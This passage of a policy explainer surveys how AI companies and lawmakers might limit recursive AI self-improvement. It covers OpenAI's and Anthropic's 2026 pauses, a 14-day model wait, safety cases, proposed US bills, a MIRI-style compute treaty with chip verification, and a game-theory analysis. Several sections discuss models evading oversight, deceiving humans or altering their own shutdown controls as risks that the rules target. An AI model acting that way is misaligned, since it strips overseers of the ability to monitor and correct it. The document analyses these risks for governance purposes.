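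Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on several developers. It argues that if it stopped and its competitors did not, people would be little safer and the most careful company would have less influence. The argument has some force, but it applies equally to every other company, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop first.

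OpenAI has a similar exception, which lets it lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It would have to acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the competitor, and judge for itself that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Astra is the only model OpenAI has declared Critical, and the category was cybersecurity. The prescribed response is the same as for self-improvement, so the case gives some idea of how a Critical finding would work in practice. After the Hugging Face breach in July, outside experts disagreed about whether a model had already reached that level. One expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network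 replied that if the breach did not count, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold worked.

OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training, then designated Astra as Critical on 1 September in its *Path to Astra*. By then it had restarted its largest planned run, and it released the model that month with stronger safeguards. In practice, "halt further development" therefore meant halting until OpenAI was satisfied with safeguards it had specified itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had noted that the company had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

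### What the companies paused in 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the breach and the early evidence about Astra as the company's main reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning meant for deployment, and it delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI also tightened sandboxes, network access and permissions. In September it again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost".

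The new safeguards use compute as well as time. OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20% overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If that overhead came out of the 10,000 chip-hours of the company in the running example, about 8,300 would be left for research. A strict compute limit would then give the company a reason to monitor less, so the limit should either exclude monitoring or reserve a share for it.

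Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but later postponed this to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The Straits Times reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects and had set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models.

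Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial in an industry where only a few months separate the leading American companies. But the delay applies to one training run, and research on algorithms can continue during it. If efficiency triples every year, six weeks of research make the postponed run about 13% more efficient, so Anthropic recovers part of what it gave up.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is much more skeptical. It argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products while the training run was delayed. The essay does acknowledge that Anthropic had already told investors, in its stock-market filing of 26 October, that it was putting off pretraining by more than a month, and that a false statement there would carry legal risk. The filing makes it likely that the company did postpone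 something, but not that the delay was much of a sacrifice.

None of these companies gave its self-improvement threshold as the reason for a pause. OpenAI cited security and cyber capabilities, and Anthropic acted nine months after dropping its promise to stop. Companies can evidently slow down, and start again, without a binding rule.

### Fourteen days without the newest model

The 14-day wait is the only one of these measures aimed directly at self-improvement. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment, Tech Trenches reports, and The Straits Times adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. (The 60 to 90 days that he recommends would be a matter for legislation.)

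Researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. If the new model would make them 10% faster, a 14-day wait sets them back by about a day and a quarter. If it would make them twice as fast, they lose seven days. A 90-day wait would set them back by about eight days in the first case and 45 in the second. The wait therefore slows research only slightly while models improve gradually, and slows it more as each generation contributes more. It would delay research by its full length only if the new model could do something the old one could not do at all, such as build a successor unaided.

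Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. This is sensible, since the people who do that work most need to study the new model, but it is hard to define which projects qualify. For example, when Claude agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one, they were solving a safety problem, and the solution was a better way to train the stronger model. Anthropic decides whether such a project is exempt.

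Anthropic has also restricted other people's use of its models for AI research. Fortune (2026) reported in June that when outsiders asked Claude Fable 5 for help with some kinds of advanced AI development, Anthropic had a less capable model answer without telling them. Anthropic promised more transparency after researchers complained. One of them, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse, saying that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work and that everyone else should have access. The 14-day wait is a brief version of the limit he proposed on the company's own use.

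### Making the case before training

A company can also require evidence of safety before it continues development. Engineers present such evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For self-improving AI, the useful time to make this case is before a training run, because the finished model may start helping to build its successor within days.

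Anthropic's policy in 2025 called for something similar, an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. OpenAI's more recent proposal would have developers show that their safeguards are sufficient each time their models are about to pass a capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main test would be monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because more capable models have proved harder to monitor. Anthropic does a small version of this by assessing the monitorability of significant new algorithms before using them in training.

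These requirements put the burden of proof on the developer, which a threshold alone does not. But a case written before training has to rely on tests of earlier models, and in the NanoGPT incident those tests would have been misleading. OpenAI also acknowledges that applying shared standards will take some judgement. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals, along with finding ways for people to remain part of the self-improvement loop. A company with both goals will find it hard to judge its own case alone.

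### What the rules limit, and who checks

| Rule | What it limits | Who decides whether the company has kept to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Critical level | All further development | OpenAI's leaders, with board oversight |
| OpenAI's 2026 pauses | Time, and compute for its most capable models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's twofold test | Neither compute nor use directly; it calls for security and monitoring | Anthropic, with some outside review |
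| Anthropic's pretraining delay | The start of one training run | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Use of a new model, for a set time | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 restriction | Customers' use of the model for AI development | Anthropic |

None of these rules limits a company's total compute. OpenAI's pauses come closest, but the chips they free can go to other models, as happened in August with most of the chips taken from Astra.

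Outside review has been useful. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's November review corrected the impression that the models were clearly below the threshold. But METR can review only what Anthropic agrees to show it, and it can't order a pause.

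Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could have requested an external review of the August document but had not done so. The document includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. That review may catch errors, but Claude is also the system being assessed.

Outside scrutiny is even harder where a company has made no binding commitments. Nathan Calvin, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objects that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote to supplement its policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Automated AI research happens almost entirely inside the company, often with models that no customer has used.

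McCandlish defends the redactions in METR's November assessment by arguing that details of what is driving the speed-up would help other developers go faster. His reason is serious, and it will apply to any future review in which the reviewers learn exactly how a company's AI is improving its successors. METR lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers at least know where the gaps are.

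## Proposed laws and treaties on self-improving AI

Few laws apply to an AI model that a company uses only for its own research. One is California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, which covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess catastrophic risks from their own use of such models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Because these duties only require disclosure, California cannot use them to stop a training run, and a company can use a new model to develop its successor the day training ends.

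Most of the European Union AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply once a model is put on the market. The Act's recitals exempt a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could claim this exemption for a model used only for research, but a regulator could answer that a model used to build the next product is essential to that product. Once a model is on the market, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the developer must then assess and reduce risks from its development as well as its use. The Act does not set a minimum time between one model and the next.

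Five proposals would go further, but none was in force in December 2026. Amodei outlined a legal waiting period, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggested moving compute out of risky research. Members of Congress announced two bans, and researchers at MIRI drafted a treaty.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Trigger | Who would enforce it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
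| Amodei's outline | Use of a new model to improve later ones, for 60 to 90 days at first | A "significantly more capable" frontier model | A federal agency | An essay, with no bill |
| Institute for Progress plan | Chips and staff in the riskiest automated research | A threshold that nobody has set yet | Undecided | A policy report |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence for good, and other advanced AI until rules exist | What a system can do | A new federal department | Unveiled in September |
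| Human Control Over AI Act | Self-improving models, until an agency approves them | A model improves itself or changes its own controls | A new licensing agency | Announced in September |
| MIRI researchers' treaty | Training runs, clusters of chips and AI research | 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and 16 chips | Member states, led by the US and China | A draft |

### A legal wait between models

Amodei's waiting period would apply to every frontier company, unlike the 14-day wait that Anthropic has imposed on itself. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile but detailed commentary, reports that an agency could substantially extend the initial wait of 60 to 90 days. The rule would probably include narrow exceptions for work on alignment, security and safety. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor because it would slow a process that feeds itself.

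The phrase "significantly more capable" leaves a loophole. A company could train ten models, each slightly better than the last, and argue that none was a significant advance. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the best one that has already completed its waiting period.

Someone also has to check what the new model is doing during those weeks. Amodei proposes placing evaluators inside every frontier company, with about as much access as employees have, like the supervisors who work inside banks. They could check which projects had used the new model and whether an exempt safety project was really about capability. Outsiders couldn't learn this by counting the company's chips, since the total might not change.

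The outline also covers the stages before the wait. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before training it, using it internally or selling it. An agency would set capability thresholds, with safety and security requirements for each, and block the training or use of models too capable for the safeguards in place. Amodei suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, for this role.

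He prefers this kind of blocking to a cap on compute. Unlike a fixed cap on operations, a capability threshold does not loosen as algorithms improve. But it is harder to apply before a training run starts, because an agency can calculate how many operations the run will use but has to predict what the model will be able to do.

### Too weak, or a gift to incumbents

Andrew Yoon, head of research at the safety nonprofit CivAI, thinks the waits are too short. He told TechCrunch that nothing in the outline would stop AI progress from speeding up dramatically (Common Dreams, 2026). He is right that a wait does not limit how much each model improves on the last. The agency could lengthen the wait, but the protection would then depend on officials acting before they have seen the danger, against the interests of companies that lose money every week they wait.

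Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict a model's dangers, so companies might carry on much as before with official approval. This is a stronger objection to the thresholds than to the wait, which applies to any significantly better model whether or not anyone has found a danger in it.

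Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, likes much of the essay but doubts that Anthropic will act on it. According to Common Dreams, he said the only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft from October. That draft would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when it posed an imminent threat of catastrophe. Amodei's outline is close to the opposite on both points, since he wants states to be free to adopt stronger rules and the government to be able to block models without showing an imminent risk. As a test, Bullock suggested writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it.

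Other critics think the plan is too strong, or strong in the wrong way. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects established companies to write rules that only firms with many lawyers can follow. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had attacked earlier ideas for federal testing in August as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues.

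Hot Air adds that the outside evaluators come from the same small movement as Anthropic's founders and funders. That is a fair concern if the evaluators are to have legal powers over Anthropic's rivals. But METR, the evaluator that has examined Anthropic most closely, publicly disagreed with it about how close the company was to its own threshold, which a captured evaluator would not be expected to do.

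The argument about incumbents is strongest for rules with fixed costs. Testing, audits and resident evaluators cost a small company a larger share of its budget than a large one, as Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) said of Amodei's September proposals. How many small companies would pay depends on who counts as a frontier developer. Hot Air reports the complaint that sample legislation from Anthropic set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, when the largest models now take about 10²⁷. A threshold at 1% of the frontier would cover companies far from it. There is an innocent reason to set it low: if efficiency triples each year, 10²⁵ operations would do the work of today's 10²⁷ in a little over four years. The threshold would not need to start so low if an agency could change it each year.

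The waiting period itself helps incumbents less. It doesn't affect a start-up that has no frontier model, and it binds the leading company first. Freedom Bunker objects that 60 to 90 days is a large part of any American company's lead, because Amodei himself writes that the leading companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if two companies are three months apart and both must wait 90 days, they will still be three months apart afterwards.

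Mandatory waits would shrink American companies' lead over companies that do not have to wait. Amodei puts American models at most six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If each new American model would double the pace of research, a 90-day wait would set American companies back about 45 days, and four such waits would use up a six-month lead. This is a reason to bring China into an agreement, or to keep the waits short until it joins.

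In 2025, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later worked on AI in the Trump White House, proposed an alternative to a single regulator. The government would authorise and oversee private bodies that certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would avoid Le Pogam's problem of one agency holding the switch, and private bodies might update their standards faster than a legislature could. But the protection gives developers little incentive to certify models that have no customers, and those are the models most likely to be building successors.

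### Moving chips out of risky research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "pace" automated AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when developers in a given place build AI above a set level of capability. The Institute for Progress found the word too vague to act on and proposed a conditional version of pacing.

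In that version, officials would first work out which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks, and set a threshold for each. If companies crossed a threshold, incentives would lead them to move chips and staff out of that research. Those resources could go to getting existing AI to more users, building new applications, doing safety research, or helping society withstand what new models can do. The Institute for Progress stresses that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. The institute wants to avoid a jump in capability every week or every day.

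Suppose the company in the running example uses 6,000 of its 10,000 chip-hours for automated research and 4,000 for serving customers. When it crosses the threshold, it moves the 6,000 to serving customers or to safety work. It keeps all its chips and may earn more from them, so it has less reason to resist than it would under a cap. The plan also deals with the kind of displacement that followed OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, because it specifies where the chips should go.

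The same features make the plan easy to undo. A company could return the chips to research overnight and use the extra revenue from customers to buy more. Enforcers would also have to tell the two uses apart. An agent that answers customers' questions and one that designs training methods run on the same model and the same kind of chip, and either might write code all day.

The Institute for Progress says it has not decided which activities the thresholds should cover, or whether the government should try to influence where the resources go. It considers the case for pacing uncertain. It thinks the evidence supports the employees' claim that companies are moving quickly towards full automation, but that the claims that this is dangerous and that pacing would help rest on more qualitative arguments. It still wants preparation to begin, partly because it fears that a frightened public would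 otherwise demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres.

Its recommendations therefore had to pass five tests. They had to target only serious and irreversible harms, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be worthwhile even if the risks proved small. They also had to avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage, and avoid creating a regulator that others could easily misuse. The 23 that passed include a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, prizes for verification technology, a data centre built so that outsiders can fully verify its use, and better ways for intelligence agencies to monitor other countries' compute. None of these measures would limit self-improvement, but a government would need most of them to enforce any limit.

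### Two bans

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Work on other advanced AI would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had issued safety rules. Companies would then have to submit a plan to the department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing one to the public.

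According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, the department would monitor existing systems at every stage. It would also supervise the removal of abilities such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke or evaded the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

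The bill also bans systems with "precursor" traits, which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Read literally, the self-modification trait is both too broad and too narrow. It would cover the Darwin Gödel Machine, which modified its own functions for about $22,000 and posed no threat to anyone. Yet a model that designs a separate successor without changing itself, which is what people most fear, would fall outside it. The deception trait might already cover many models on sale. Much would depend on how the department interpreted these terms.

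Most of the opposition Casar described was to a compulsory pause in one country without an international agreement. Some supporters of a halt also worry about a pause in one country alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) estimates that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The bill directs the new department to seek agreements with other countries, but the domestic pause would take effect whether or not any had been reached.

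Representative Ro Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act targets self-improvement more directly. *Civilizational extinction risk* (Stan, 2026) relays CNBC's account of a summary Khanna shared in late September. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. The ban would last until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. That agency would license the training and use of frontier models, regulate the chips that companies use, and set standards for sandboxes and kill switches. Independent auditors inside each company would report directly to the agency.

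Khanna's proposal is the only one of the five that addresses a system's goals. An auditor would have trouble enforcing that part, because nobody can yet reliably tell when a model's goals have changed. A change to a shutdown control is much easier to find, since it usually leaves a trace in code or a log. Khanna would also make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards or logging, which would give the people who maintain the logs a personal reason to keep them accurate.

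It is harder to decide when a model improves itself "on its own". By Anthropic's count, Claude already led about a quarter of the company's recorded AI research in August, under human supervision. The ban would cover almost nothing if one employee's approval meant the model wasn't acting on its own, but it would cover ordinary work at every AI company if any AI contribution counted. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Khanna has called for a ban on AI that can improve itself and exceed human ability, but this describes a possible outcome and doesn't specify the step at which the law should intervene.

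Both bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes them first, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then take control of Congress, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian news report. That change should help bills from Casar, Khanna and Sanders get a hearing, but the bills would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. In September, Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

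### A treaty that counts operations

Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superintelligence worldwide, possibly for decades. Their treaty is the only one of the five proposals that puts a firm limit on compute. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries would join, and it would sort training runs by size:

- Below 10²² operations, anyone could train a model without permission.
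- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal.

Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many operations as the upper limit allows, and the largest models of late 2026 reportedly take about 1,000 times as many. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models.

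The running example shows what the lower limit would mean. An H100, a widely used AI chip, performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. In 10,000 chip-hours it would perform

10,000 × 3,600 × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 1.8 × 10²² operations.

A company would therefore need the coalition's approval to put its whole allowance into one training run, but not to divide it among many small experiments.

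The treaty would ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. At the same speed, 16 H100s would take about two weeks to reach the lower limit and about four years to reach the upper limit. A hidden cluster of 1,000 would reach the upper limit in a little over three weeks, so the treaty's success depends on finding clusters that are small by industry standards.

### How inspectors would check

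Verification would begin with the chips. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised, expensive chips that few companies can make, so the coalition could track new ones from the factory. Chips already in use would be harder to find. To find them, governments would combine sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, intelligence, tips from whistleblowers, and inspections at short notice.

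Some other plans would ask owners to declare their chips, or would track only new chips because these will soon outnumber the old ones. Scher and colleagues reject both approaches because each superpower would assume that the other had hidden some chips, and because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, even if they are a small share of the world's total. They also doubt that software on the chips could replace inspections at first, since owners might refuse to install it on chips that inspectors could not find.

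After finding the chips, inspectors would have to establish what they are being used for, starting with whether they are training a model or running a finished one, which is called inference. In the early years, this would require continuing physical access to the machines. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips so that owners could use them more freely with fewer inspections.

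These checks suit a limit on large training runs better than a limit on self-improvement. Much automated research consists of inference, in which agents read, plan and write code, and experiments too small to notice. The Claude agents that outdid two human researchers on a safety problem used about $18,000 of compute. That is less than the 2025 price of a single H100, which was about $31,000 based on the price Scher and colleagues give for 16. An inspector who looked only for large training runs would have missed the experiment.

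### Why the treaty also limits research

Better algorithms would weaken any fixed compute limit, including the treaty's. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the coalition would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and about two after the second to keep the treaty equally strict. In the third year, the limit would fall below one chip. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's own computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

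Progress sometimes comes in sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A discovery of that size would give an unmonitored group of 16 chips the power of 115, and inspectors might have no warning. A different way of building AI might need so little compute that chip limits would not matter.

The treaty would therefore also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Exceptions would protect narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the prohibited research, so governments could watch for it through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only methods from an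 approved list. An unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done prohibited research.

They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the treaty would mean giving up useful technology and America's lead, risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors, and giving governments powers they could abuse. On abuse, they reply that an unregulated race might leave superintelligence under the control of ten people or fewer. That comparison depends on their forecast that, without a treaty, someone would build a superintelligence and keep control of it. But they mainly fear that nobody would keep control, in which case the comparison is between a risk of tyranny with the treaty and a risk of extinction without it.

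They believed the treaty would have been sufficient if governments had adopted it when they wrote it in 2025, but their most serious caveat was that more capable AI or new development methods could undermine it. They give the example of a model that can already do much of the work of AI research. Limits on training would then come too late, because people could run the model to find better algorithms that make the limits obsolete. Governments would have to control inference too, which would be far more intrusive.

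By late 2026 that case was much closer to happening. It also weakens the checks on research, which depend on few people being able to do it. If a model can do the research, a government can run thousands of copies in a secret facility, without relying on researchers who might take jobs abroad or talk to inspectors.

Scher and colleagues accept that no government is ready to sign. They suggest starting with measures that build trust and transparency, and adding the limits in stages. The Institute for Progress similarly wants the United States to use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures. Meanwhile, the number of chips that verifiers would have to find keeps growing.

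### When one side holds back

Scher and colleagues assume that no country will stop unless others do. Conitzer tests this idea with a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that goes ahead gains 1, and each project causes expected damage of r to both players. The result depends on the size of r and on whether a second project adds to the danger:

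| Damage r | How the risks combine | Best choice if the other goes ahead | Best choice if the other holds back | What each player ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | They add up | Go ahead | Go ahead | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | They add up | Go ahead | Go ahead | −1/2 |
| 3/2 | They add up | Hold back | Hold back | 0 |
| 3/2 | The second adds nothing | Go ahead | Hold back | −1/2 or 0 |

When the players' risks add together, going ahead changes a player's own result by 1 − r, whatever the other does. A player therefore goes ahead if r is below 1 and holds back if it is above 1. Between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players go ahead although both would be better off if neither did. At r = 3/4, each player gains 1/4 by breaking a promise to stop, even if it knows the other has stopped, so an agreement needs a penalty larger than 1/4.

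In the last row, the second project adds no danger. In Conitzer's example, self-improvement either always ends humanity or never does, and nobody knows which. If one player has already gone ahead, the other might as well collect the benefit, but if neither has, neither wants to be first. He compares them to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if they lived there alone, but if one is already burning candles, the other gains nothing by abstaining.

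Here a reliable inspector can do the work of a penalty. Suppose that a player believes the other will hold back with probability p. Going ahead yields 1 − r, and holding back yields −r(1 − p), so holding back is better when

p > 1/r.

A player has to be more than two-thirds sure at r = 3/2, but only just over 10% sure at r = 10. Verification does not have to be perfect, and players need less of it the worse they think the danger is.

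Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two extremes. If a second project adds a fraction s of its own risk, a player whose rival has already gone ahead should still hold back when s × r is above 1. At r = 3/2, this happens when the second project adds more than two-thirds of its own risk. The common argument that "they will do it anyway" therefore justifies going ahead only when one more project adds little to the danger.

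The game assumes that a player can do nothing about the damage from the other's project. This leaves out the best argument for racing, that going ahead might stop the other side from finishing first or make its system less dangerous. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he rejects a pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. If going ahead could reduce the damage from the other's project, it would be worth more than 1, and players would need a larger r or a stronger agreement to hold back.

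The players may also disagree about r, and one that believes it is 1/4 will go ahead whatever its rival thinks. The signs from China are mixed. China's official AI safety framework warns of a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, according to Hot Air, but 33 researchers from Chinese companies, universities and a state-backed laboratory published a road map towards it in September. A foreign ministry spokesman dismissed Amodei's call for a slowdown that month as part of a pattern of "fearmongering".

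### When to lift the limits

Nearly all these proposals would eventually allow self-improvement, so someone has to decide what would make it safe enough. Conitzer's working group took on that task at the FAR.AI event in October. Its leader wanted a list of specific, achievable conditions. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and declined to take part. The others, all sceptical, filled a spreadsheet over two sessions.

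There were many proposed conditions but little agreement. Some were practical, such as fixing weaknesses in computer security first. Others required a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. One was to ensure that the resulting AI would not send out probes and take over most of the universe, which Conitzer thinks was a serious proposal.

He believes they differed because they were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, still confined mostly to computers. Better security would be a sensible way to prepare for that. Others imagined AI that ran factories and robots but reasoned in ways people could follow. The third possibility was AI that people could no longer understand, so it could not usefully consult them. A condition sufficient for the first case might be irrelevant to the third.

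Sanders and Casar would end their proposed pause when a department issues safety rules, and Khanna would end his proposed ban when an agency approves. Both proposals leave the conditions to officials who have not yet been appointed. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions, including an alignment field with years of proven success and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details open. Conitzer first wants people to be able to think clearly about what self-improvement would lead to, which he thinks no one can do yet.
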